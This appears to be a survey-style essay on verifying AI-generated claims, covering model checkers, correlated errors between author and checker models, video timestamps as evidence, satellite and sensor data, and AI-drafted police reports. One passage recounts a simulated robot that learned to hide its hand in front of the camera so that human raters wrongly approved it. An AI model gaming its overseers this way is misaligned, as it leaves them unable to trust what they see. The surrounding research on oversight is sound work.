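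Dividing a text by argument instead of by page might keep related pieces together. Ma proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions, so that a reviewer can inspect one link at a time. But making a blueprint takes expert judgment, and a reviewer would still have to notice any assumption the author left out.

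### What a model checker returns

A model checker usually receives the input and either the report or one claim from it. The checker can return a verdict, a critique, or a list of suspect statements with the passages that contradict them.

Suppose the claim is that the buyer can leave the supply contract with 60 days' notice. If the checker returns only "unsupported", a person can't tell whether the checker is right without searching the contract. A critique such as "the claim ignores restrictions elsewhere" gives them an idea of what to look for. If the critique is "Clause 31.7 on page 287 suspends clause 14.2 for five years", they can confirm it in about a minute.

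This makes it easy to confirm the errors the checker reports, but not to find those it misses. An empty list amounts to a claim that the report has no errors, and a person can verify that only by repeating the check or by measuring how often the checker misses errors.

*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that stores each answer it gives about a claim along with the source. A fixed formula combines the answers into a verdict and limits how far any single answer can change the result. A person who doubts a verdict can trace it back to the answers and passages it was based on.

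Checkers that aren't required to point to the source text can accept claims that only roughly match it. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines notes in which an AI system has turned hearsay into fact, as when "a driver heard that the brakes had failed" becomes "the brakes failed". On real notes, a model judge missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had found misleading, often explaining that the note preserved the "core fact". A larger model did better but still missed some. The judge quoted the source without being asked on 89 of 90 items, so the researchers recommend making a verdict depend on the quoted text.

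### Tests on whole books

*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether current models can find errors in summaries of novel passages 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Half of the summaries contained errors, some natural and some planted. The checker read the passage and the summary, then scored how well they agreed.

| Checker | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens | Accuracy at 100,000 tokens |
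|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The longest texts came with only 100 summaries, so each figure in the last column could be off by eight or nine points. Longer texts seem to have hurt some models but not others. Developers have since released stronger models.

The published scores imply that at 100,000 tokens DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted eight or nine of the 50 faulty summaries and rejected eight or nine of the 50 good ones. Faulty summaries may be less common in practice than in this test. If one summary in ten were faulty, about 2% of the summaries the checker accepted would be faulty, but two-thirds of those it rejected would be good. Somebody would have to review the rejected summaries to find these false alarms, which is much quicker if each rejection comes with a passage.

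Some false alarms occurred because the checker treated rewording as an error. Checkers also sometimes found an error but then concluded there was none.

The researchers also tried splitting each summary into short segments, comparing each segment with the most similar parts of the novel, and accepting the summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 did slightly better this way, reaching 75% at 100,000 tokens. The older DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing, probably because it made more mistakes per segment and one mistake was enough to reject a good summary.

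Measuring the accuracy of book summaries requires people who know the books. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to judge 3,158 claims from AI summaries of 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024. The readers had already read the books, but the work still took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the four other models.

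Kim and colleagues then had models check 723 of the claims, 69 of which were false. They scored each checker with F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its objections that were right. A perfect checker scores 1. Claude 3 Opus, given the whole book, scored 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book, 0.25 with five passages found by a search program, and 0.26 with the quotations the human readers had picked as evidence.

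Short passages worked badly partly because about half of the false claims could be refuted only indirectly, by reasoning from events in the story. One reader remarked that for claims about a book's style, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". The checkers in *LongNovel* look better than those in *FABLES*, but the *LongNovel* checkers judged whole summaries, half of which were faulty, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much models have improved.

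Checking claims one by one also misses whatever the summary leaves out. Readers complained of important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

Suppose a report contains 100 errors. A checker that catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, misses 20. But if the checker would have made 50 of the same mistakes itself, perhaps because both models misread the same kind of clause, it accepts those 50 and catches 80% of the rest, so it misses 60 in total.

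In general, if the checker shares a fraction r of the author's errors and catches a fraction d of the rest, the fraction left is

r + (1 − r)(1 − d)

If r is one half, a checker would still miss the 50 errors it agrees with, even if it caught all the others. Running the same checker again may find some of the ten it missed by chance, but not those 50.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the overlap between 15 models that judged the same statements. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both accept a given false statement is

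p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their mistakes are independent, both accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes raises this to 8.8%. In the researchers' tests, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

Using a checker from another model family made little difference when Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. With one way of reading the activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

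The models in that study judged statements that neither had written. Errors may overlap more when a model checks its own work. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a new session with the source of each answer hidden. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. So as models improve, they may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

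Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in documents and code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. In *LongNovel*, a vote among three models scored 82.0% on the shortest texts, against 78.5% for the best single model. On texts of 64,000 tokens or more, the vote did no better than the best single model.

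A checker that works in a completely different way can add more. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines whether numbers in papers written by AI agents can be traced to the sources given for them. A language model accepted 36% of the untraceable claims. A simple program that looked for exact matches between the claim and the source made different mistakes. When both accepted a claim, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. But they agreed on only about half of the traceable claims, leaving the rest for a person to check.

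Using a checker with a different design doesn't guarantee different errors, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two tended to make mistakes on the same items.

### Measuring the overlap with a small sample

Some shared errors can be found without human checking. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposites, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

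To estimate the full overlap, a person has to check a random sample of the author's claims and count how many of the errors the checker caught. Suppose the sample contains 20 errors. The independent checker from the earlier example would miss about four of them, and the one that shares half of the author's errors would miss about 12. If a company assumes it has the second kind of checker whenever eight or more errors are missed, it will confuse the two only 2% or 3% of the time.

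If one claim in ten is wrong, people would have to check about 200 claims to find 20 errors. At the rates in *FABLES*, that would take about 18 hours and cost $330 if they already knew the books.

Planted errors can't replace this sample. The author didn't make them, so the checker may have no tendency to repeat them, and it could catch 80% in both cases. Comparing catch rates for planted and genuine errors is still useful. If the checker catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of genuine ones, it may share half of the author's mistakes, or the genuine errors may simply be harder to find.

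In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled all 492 sentences in a sample of 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. The most accurate model judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate disagreed on up to 29%. These rates combine missed errors with false alarms, so a company would need to count the two separately to estimate how many errors its checker misses.

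*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people should do this kind of checking. Raters agreed much more closely when they judged a summary clause by clause than when they gave it one overall score. On summaries of stories, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100.

Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order as judging all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order. But scores varied 30% to 40% more between raters, and Krishna and colleagues warn that a partial check may miss problems in summaries with few errors.

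Judging fewer clauses didn't reduce how much people had to read. Nearly all the raters said they had to read the entire source, which was typically 3,000 to 5,000 words. Highlighting the relevant sentences made little difference overall, and accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. But it saved time at the start. Raters typically spent 116 seconds on each of the first five clauses without highlights, and 60 seconds with highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand. People checking a thousand-page file may never get to know it well, so pointers to the evidence could save them more time than highlights saved these raters.

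An estimate from one kind of material may not hold for another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true statement, it ranked the false one as riskier 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only 64% to 66% on new ones. A company that has measured its checker on supply contracts should therefore test it on a sample of maintenance logs before using it on them.

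## Video: timestamps and clips as evidence

A timestamp can point people to the evidence in a recording, as a page number does in a contract. *TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the moment that supports an answer "the video analogue of citation". The analogy is limited because a model has usually received only some of the frames of a long recording, whereas it has often received every word of a contract it cites.

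### Frames the model never received

Video takes far more tokens than text. Sinha, Reilly and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIMEPROVE* that a common type of image encoder turns each frame into 729 tokens, so an hour of video at one frame per second takes about 2.6 million tokens. The ten-hour warehouse recording would take 26 million, even after dropping 24 of every 25 frames.

Developers therefore give the model a sample of frames, usually evenly spaced. One of the systems tested in *VideoNexus* (2026) takes one frame per second, up to 2,048 frames, which is enough for 34 minutes of video. Spread over ten hours, 2,048 frames would be 17.6 seconds apart.

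Suppose the model gets a frame every ten seconds, and a forklift passes within a metre of a worker from 09:15:33 to 09:15:35. Neither the frame at 09:15:30 nor the one at 09:15:40 shows the close pass. If an event lasts d seconds and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is d/g, or 100% if d is at least g.

| Frames taken from ten hours | Time between frames | Chance that a frame shows a two-second event |
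|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 1 second | 100% |
| 3,600 | 10 seconds | 20% |
| 2,048 | 17.6 seconds | 11% |
| 64 | 9.4 minutes | 0.4% |

The model can still write about those two seconds. If one frame shows the forklift approaching the worker and the next shows it driving away, the model may report that it passed at a safe distance, which is a guess, though it reads like an observation. Even a frame from the right moment may not be enough, since a still image of a worker holding a box doesn't show whether they are lifting it or putting it down.

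Some systems search the recording before they answer. *Video-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes one that skims the whole video at a low frame rate, picks the stretches that seem relevant, and samples those again at a higher rate, keeping the total number of frames fixed. With 2,048 frames, for example, it could use 1,800 for the skim, one every 20 seconds, and the other 248 for two minutes of video at two frames per second. The skim would probably miss the close pass, but it might show a forklift and a worker in the same aisle, which is a good reason to look more closely. The system doesn't return to stretches where the skim shows nothing of interest.

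Sinha and colleagues first run a small program that needs little compute over the entire video to list which actions occur and when. A small language model then proposes answers with time windows, and a larger model processes only those clips and accepts or rejects each proposal. On recordings of people at home that averaged 21 minutes, the system reached 44.8% accuracy, with the larger model processing about two minutes of video per question. When the larger model instead went through evenly sampled video, it processed almost 17 minutes per question and reached only 34.7%. The system also returns the clip that led the larger model to accept the answer, so a person can watch it. But the first program recognises only the actions it was trained on, so it may miss an unusual event.

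### Scoring a timestamp

A *temporal pointer* is an evidence pointer made up of a start time and an end time. Researchers compare it with the span that people marked as the true one, mostly using two scores. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the time the two spans share, divided by the time that either covers. *Intersection over prediction* (IoP) is the share of the model's span that lies inside the true one:

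IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

IoP = |P ∩ G| / |P|

Here P is the model's span, G is the true span, and the bars stand for length in seconds. Suppose a forklift stays within a metre of someone from 14:07:30 to 14:07:40. The table shows the scores for four possible pointers to this ten-second event.

| Pointer | Length | IoU | IoP | Share of the event in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:07:15 to 14:07:55 | 40 s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
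| 14:07:34 to 14:07:36 | 2 s | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 14:07:35 to 14:07:45 | 10 s | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 14:07:41 to 14:07:51 | 10 s | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The 40-second pointer scores 0.25 on both measures because it contains the whole event and three times as much other footage. IoP is the more important score to a manager about to watch the clip, since it gives the share of viewing time that the event will fill. But the manager would probably still choose the 40-second clip, which adds 30 seconds of viewing but shows the whole event. The two-second clip has a perfect IoP but might leave out the moment when the forklift came closest. The last column, which neither score measures, is therefore at least as important to the manager.

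Both scores also give a near miss zero. The last pointer starts one second too late and scores the same as a pointer to the wrong hour, even though a manager who rewound a little would find the event. Zhu and colleagues wanted training to reward near misses, so they added a score based on how far the predicted span would have to move to match the true one. The last pointer is 11 seconds off and gets exp(−11/10), or 0.33, on that score, while a pointer an hour off gets practically nothing.

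### Right answers with the wrong clip

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give both an answer and the evidence for it. The benchmark has 2,067 videos, about three minutes long on average, and 11,838 questions. For each question, the model has to write an answer and list the events that support it, with a time span and a short description for each.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges the answers. *Relaxed accuracy* gives full credit for a correct answer and half credit for a partly correct one. EG-F1 measures the evidence. A listed event counts as a match only if its IoU with a reference event reaches a threshold and the two descriptions are similar enough in meaning. If a model lists three events and the reference lists two, with one matching pair, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and EG-F1 is 0.4, or 40 on the benchmark's scale of 100. The researchers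 average the score over three settings, from lenient to strict.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed answer accuracy | 45.95% | 70.95% |
| Evidence: times and descriptions, average EG-F1 | 10.56 | 56.34 |
| Lenient setting | 25.60 | 84.61 |
| Strict setting | 1.99 | 36.74 |
| Evidence: times only, IoU of at least 0.5 | 22.39 | 68.75 |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the best answers of the models tested, but it trailed people by much more on evidence than on answers. Its evidence score is low partly because the scoring requires similar wording, which also lowered people's scores in the strict setting. The gap is still large when only the times are scored. The human figures come from three people who each answered the same 200 questions.

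A model can use a video and still point to the wrong part of it. When Huang and colleagues took the video away from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its relaxed accuracy fell from 28% to 4%. The model had clearly used something in the footage, but it couldn't locate it accurately. The models also received only 64 frames per video, about one every three seconds, which limited how precisely they could place a short event.

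Models did better on the multiple-choice test in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses clips of up to 200 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 83.7% of the time, and its time spans had an average IoU of 0.43 and an average IoP of 0.57. A person who watched those spans would therefore have spent a little over half their time on relevant footage. The benchmark also asks models to outline the relevant objects frame by frame, which would help a viewer who has the right span but doesn't know which of six forklifts to watch.

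The researchers checked that the marked objects were evidence by blurring them into large blocks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, compared with 76% when they blurred other parts of the picture. The model still got most questions right with the main evidence hidden, presumably by using the rest of the scene or the answer options. A right answer on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the event.

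Newer models still have trouble finding when events happen in a video. *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 820 videos averaging six minutes. The models had to answer questions about what happened, find when an event took place, such as a particular player's dunk, and mark where something was in the picture. Each task had two versions, one that described the target in words and one that also showed an image of it, and a model scored well only if it did well on both. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 42.8% overall. The paper reports that models could be good at answering questions but bad at finding the moment, and that even the leading models struggled to give precise times. Because these were separate tasks, the results don't show how often a correct answer came with a bad clip.

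### Training models to point

Rewarding a model for right answers does little to improve the timestamps and clips it cites as evidence. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, and its relaxed accuracy rose from 28% to 36%, but its evidence score rose only from 3.3 to 4.2. When they also rewarded good evidence, accuracy reached 43% and the evidence score reached 12.3, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's. Khan and Bhuyan similarly found that, in text, rewarding correct answers did not make citations noticeably more faithful.

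Training a model to locate evidence more accurately may barely improve its answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 160,000 examples that included time spans and object outlines. Its average overlap with the reference annotations (IoU) rose from 0.01 to 0.21, but its answers improved by only one percentage point.

Chen, Xiao and Yang (2026), in *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering*, trained a model called LOVER to return one time span with each answer. They rewarded intersection over prediction (IoP) instead of intersection over union (IoU), arguing that a few frames are enough to answer most questions and that the exact start and end of an event are often debatable. They printed the time on every frame so the model could read it, and trained the model on long events before shorter ones.

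On a benchmark of 40-second videos, LOVER gave a correct answer with at least half of its clip inside the true span for 32.7% of questions, compared with 26.1% for the model it was built from. It answered 75% of questions about short events correctly, but only 23% both correctly and with a good clip. For long events, the figures were 80% and 70%. Long events are easier partly because they fill more of a 40-second video, so even a poorly chosen clip often falls inside one. A two-second close pass in a ten-hour recording would be far harder to locate than any event in this test.

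An IoP reward could teach a model to return a single frame from the middle of each event, because that would earn the full reward. This doesn't seem to have happened with LOVER, since its average IoU also rose, from 0.31 to 0.34.

Small models with the right training can now find moments in a video better than some large general models. On a set of long videos, Zhu and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model reached an average IoU of 0.48, compared with 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for GPT-5. They trained it on 93,000 examples, about 12,000 of which had several separate spans, so it can also locate an event that happens more than once. A company could use such a model to find clips for claims that a stronger model has written. But because the model would choose the clips to fit a claim already written, there would be the same risk of cherry-picking as with citations added to a finished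 text.

### Whether people watch the clip

No published experiment appears to have timed people checking the same claims about a video with and without timestamps. A timestamp plainly saves time on a ten-hour recording, but we don't know how much time it saves on ordinary videos or whether people catch more errors with it.

A few studies come close to testing whether timestamps help people check claims about video. *ViSIL* (2026) timed people answering questions from a text summary, from one or three images with a summary, or from the full video, but it allowed only one viewing and no skipping, so people could not have used a timestamp to jump to the relevant part. For *Beyond Static Artifacts* (2026), a benchmark of faked videos, volunteers took 1.5 to 5 minutes to check each question. Chen and colleagues inspected 500 of their training questions, each with a marked time span, in about ten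 hours, or about 72 seconds each. None of these studies had a comparison group without timestamps.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether people look at the footage at all. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For part of the second group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

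In that third round, even when videos lasted less than a minute, people gave 45% of their answers without watching the relevant part. For videos of one to five minutes, the share was 60%. Only about 20% of the answers given without watching it were right. People who had watched the relevant part did just 5 to 9 percentage points worse than those who never had an assistant. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

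Participants chose whether to watch the video, so the more careful ones may have both watched more and answered better. The study also didn't test timestamps. Citations in text have both led more people to check the source and made wrong answers seem better supported, and a link to the right ten seconds of video might have had either effect.

### What a correct clip leaves open

A clip can show a real event that isn't the one the model was asked about. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, which used head-mounted camera footage, several models were asked when the person removed an object and picked a later moment that looked much the same. A manager who watched such a clip would see the kind of event the report described and have no reason to doubt the time.

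The footage before and after a clip can also change what an event means. A worker standing beside a forklift looks unsafe in a clip, but a minute earlier the driver may have switched off the engine and waved the worker over. One remedy is to let the viewer open the full video at that moment, instead of cutting out a separate file, and watch what came before and after. The viewer still needs to know how far back to go, and the model that chose the clip may not have processed the earlier footage either.

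The camera angle can mislead a person even when they watch the right seconds. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asking which showed better behaviour. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People approved because they couldn't judge depth from the clip, and training reinforced what they approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made distances visible. Lines painted a metre apart on the warehouse floor, or a second camera, would help the manager in the same way.

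If a forklift goes behind a rack and comes out again, the report should say that part of its route was hidden. Timestamps for those seconds are useful mainly because they show the manager when the forklift was out of view.

When the model reports that something didn't happen, it has no clip to show as evidence, so the manager needs to know which frames it examined. If it received 2,048 of the recording's 900,000 frames, "no close pass found" applies to only 0.2% of them, but the report will read the same as if the model had examined the whole recording.

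*Temporal Evidence Routing with Structured Visual Evidence for TimeLogicQA* (2026) reports that giving a model the whole video and asking it directly often works for simple questions about whether an event happened, but is less reliable for repeated events and for claims that something happened every time. In the system it describes, the model lists events with their times, and an ordinary program works out the answer from the list. A reviewer can check the program's work without watching the video, but must still find out whether the list is complete.

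### Police reports from body cameras

Police departments already rely on AI-written accounts of long recordings. In 2024 Axon, which makes body cameras, released Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from the camera's audio. It doesn't use the picture, so the officer has to add anything that happened silently. Background sound can also cause errors. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried report-writing software, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the room.

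An officer has to fill in gaps the program leaves in the draft, correct it, and confirm that it is accurate before filing it. Departments can also have the program insert obvious mistakes that the officer must remove. This catches an officer who hasn't read the draft, but noticing an absurd sentence is much easier than noticing that the draft has attributed a remark to the wrong person. Officers have an advantage over the warehouse manager because they were present at the events. The prosecutors and defence lawyers who later read the report weren't there, so they depend on how carefully the officer checked it.

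For some time, outsiders had little chance of measuring how carefully officers checked the software's drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the program did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could compare them with the officers' edited versions. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that the software did not make report writing faster. The trial did not measure how many errors officers missed.

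A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police departments to disclose when AI helped write a report, have the officer sign that they reviewed it, and keep the first draft as long as the report. The signature doesn't show how carefully the officer read the report. But with the first draft and the recording both on file, an auditor can check a random sample of reports against the audio and count how many of the program's errors the officers corrected.

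## Satellite and sensor data: when the evidence itself needs an expert

The safety manager who opens a clip of a forklift knows what a forklift looks like, but satellite images can be harder to interpret. Suppose a relief agency asks a model which villages a river has flooded. The model reports that water covers the eastern half of one village and provides a satellite radar image with a dark patch outlined. The agency's coordinator can find the patch in a second but may have no idea whether it shows water.

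A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses at an angle and records how much comes back. Calm water reflects the pulses away from the satellite, so it looks dark. Runways, dry sand and ground hidden from the pulses by a steep hill often look dark too. A flooded forest can look brighter than a dry one, because the pulses bounce off the water and then off the trunks. Even after an hour, the coordinator might not be able to tell whether the dark patch is water, a runway, dry sand or ground the pulses didn't reach.

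### Finding the evidence and reading it

An evidence pointer removes most of the work of finding the evidence, but someone still has to interpret what it points to. Most people can interpret a contract clause or a video clip reasonably well, but far fewer can interpret a seismic trace, a record of how the ground moved. For example, explosions usually produce weaker shear waves, relative to their compression waves, than earthquakes do. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of wave apart will get little use from a pointer to the right ten seconds of the trace.

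It still means an expert doesn't have to search. The coordinator could pay for just ten minutes of an analyst's time, but would have to trust the analyst's interpretation.

A pointer to part of the evidence can also influence how an expert reads it. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One randomly chosen group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

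| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians when the advice was correct, especially if the problem was hard to spot. Among physicians given correct advice, 64% of those with boxes identified a broken rib, compared with 46% of those without boxes. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the groups was small and could easily be due to chance.

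Physicians shown boxes spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with 23 in the other group, and accepted it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Every physician got advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused, and most of the participants were still in training. But they had examined each X-ray before seeing the advice and could return to it afterwards, and a box around part of the image didn't prevent them from accepting a wrong account of what it showed.

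### Five ways to check a reading

The coordinator has several ways to check whether the dark patch is flood water. Each can catch some errors and miss others.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert reads the radar image | The model mistook a runway for water | The image shows too little for anyone to tell |
| An ordinary satellite photograph | The patch is sand or tarmac | Clouds or trees hide the ground |
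| A radar image from before the flood | The patch is a permanent lake | The patch changed for another reason |
| A visit to the village | The model misread the places the visitor sees | The water drained away before the visit |
| The raw data and a record of the processing | Someone used the wrong date, or software filled a gap | The sensor itself was faulty |

The second expert should ideally read the image before seeing the model's answer, since people who have already seen an answer tend to find support for it. Experts can still disagree for reasons that have little to do with the image. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) describes a project in which five people had to agree on the type of vegetation in aerial video. Some disagreements arose because the vegetation was hard to identify, but others came from typing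 errors and misread labels.

Satellite images from different dates can show when something happened as well as what it was. Olofsson and colleagues give the example of a forest fire in Yukon, Canada. An image from 3 August 2010 shows the smoke, and one from 20 September shows the burned forest. A later visit to the site would have confirmed the burn but might not have revealed its date. For slow changes in vegetation, site visits can be more informative than images.

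A second sensor adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If both satellites pass over in the morning and the flood peaks at night, both miss the peak. If the companies that process the two images use the same elevation data to fit them to a map, an error in those data can put the water in the wrong village in both images. The coordinator needs to know what the two sources have in common before treating their agreement as confirmation.

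The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization combines several of these checks in its daily work. Its worldwide network of stations records seismic waves, sound waves in the ocean and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Software at its data centre in Vienna picks out signals and groups those that seem to come from the same event. Analysts then examine the signals, remove false events, correct times and locations, and add events the software missed.

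Different sensors provide different evidence. In February 2013, seismic stations detected a North Korean nuclear test within minutes, but seismic waves alone can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. About eight weeks later, a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon consistent with a nuclear test. After North Korea's 2009 test, the network detected no radioactive xenon, probably because the gas had stayed underground, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence against a nuclear test.

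### Checking a map of a whole region

A claim about a large area can depend on millions of readings. Suppose a model maps forest clearing across 10,000 square kilometres and marks 200 of them as cleared. An overseer could check some of the marked patches, but any clearing the model missed would be somewhere in the other 9,800 square kilometres.

Olofsson and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, with the map's classes, here "cleared" and "uncleared", as the strata. People then work out what actually happened at each sampled point using better evidence, called *reference data*, which can come from a visit, a sharper image, or a more careful reading of the images the model used.

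Suppose the overseer checks 500 points and gets these results.

| Class on the map | Share of the region | Points checked | Points actually cleared | Estimated clearing, as a share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2% | 100 | 90 | 0.02 × 90/100 = 1.80% |
| Uncleared | 98% | 400 | 4 | 0.98 × 4/400 = 0.98% |
| Whole region | 100% | 500 | 94 | 2.78% |

The corrected estimate is 278 square kilometres. An overseer who checked only the marked patches would find that a tenth of them were wrong and lower the figure from 200 to 180. The clearing that the model missed adds 98 square kilometres, almost five times the amount removed by that correction.

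The map correctly classifies 98.8% of the region but shows only 65% of the cleared land (1.80/2.78). Overall accuracy is high mainly because most of the forest is still standing and the model correctly left it unmarked.

The sample is small, so the corrected figure is uncertain. If Wᵢ is a class's share of the map, nᵢ the number of points checked in it, and pᵢ the share of those points that were cleared, the standard error is

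SE = √( Σ Wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢ − 1) )

The standard error for this sample is 0.49 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 3.7%. The true cleared area is therefore probably between 182 and 374 square kilometres. The model's original figure of 200 is inside that range, so the sample suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model underestimated the clearing.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the four points in the "uncleared" class that analysts judged to be cleared, each of which represents 24.5 square kilometres. If an analyst mistook a shadow for a clearing at one of them, the estimate should be about 254 square kilometres instead of 278. Checking another 1,200 "uncleared" points would roughly halve the margin of error if about 1% of them also turned out to be cleared, while checking another 1,200 "cleared" points would hardly change it.

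The overseer still needs some points in the "cleared" class to learn how often the model's detections are right. Out of 500 random points over the whole map, only about ten would fall in that class. Olofsson and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 points for each rare kind of change and dividing the rest among the other classes in proportion to their area.

The reference data have to match the map in time and place. If the map covers changes up to July 2010, an image from September might show clearing that happened in August. If the coordinates are slightly off, the analyst may be looking at the neighbouring field. Clouds can also make some points impossible to check, and the overseer should report how many, because the estimate isn't reliable for places that nobody could check.

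Olofsson and colleagues noted that studies of land change at the time routinely failed to assess the accuracy of their final maps. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, an international coordinating body, has since published a detailed protocol for doing so, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, edited by Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025).

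### False statements about satellite images

An overseer can sample a map's fixed classes, but a model that describes a satellite image in ordinary language can make many kinds of false statement. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes about objects, such as reporting a ship that isn't there, from mistakes about the image as a whole. In one example, a model called a greyscale image a colour image, then described farmland in the corner as ten buildings. A mistake about the kind of image can lead to misreading everything in it.

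The researchers assembled 2,023 questions, including misleading ones that asked about things not in the image. Experts scored 300 answers from each of seven models. They gave half a point when they couldn't tell whether an answer was false, as sometimes happened with blurry images. The models' average scores ranged from 36% to 69%. These are older, mostly small models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current ones would perform. But the half points show that even an expert with the right image and a reference answer can be unable to tell whether a claim is true.

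Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model to check answers without a reference answer. It scored the seven models 6 to 24 points higher than the experts did. On questions about the image itself, such as its type or resolution, it gave one model 68% where the experts gave 17%. The experts scored only a sample of the answers, so some of the gap could be chance, but the checker was too lenient with every model. A larger checker came much closer to the experts' overall scores, but it had the reference answers, which an overseer checking a new image would not have.

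Some claims cannot be verified from an image alone. *GeoArbiter* (Li, 2026) distinguishes visible features, such as a runway, from a place's name or function. An overhead photograph can clearly show a large building without revealing whether it is a school or an office. One model guessed that a site was a stadium, but a map record identified it as a police facility.

Li gave three open models 28,087 satellite images and asked them to choose the main use of each site from four options. Adding nearby records from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, raised their accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. The records helped most with claims that the images couldn't settle. For one model, the share of false statements about function fell from 15.0% to 7.6%, and for names it fell from 10.3% to 2.6%. The language model that judged these statements had access to the same records, which probably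 made the improvement look larger. A judge without access to them found a smaller improvement.

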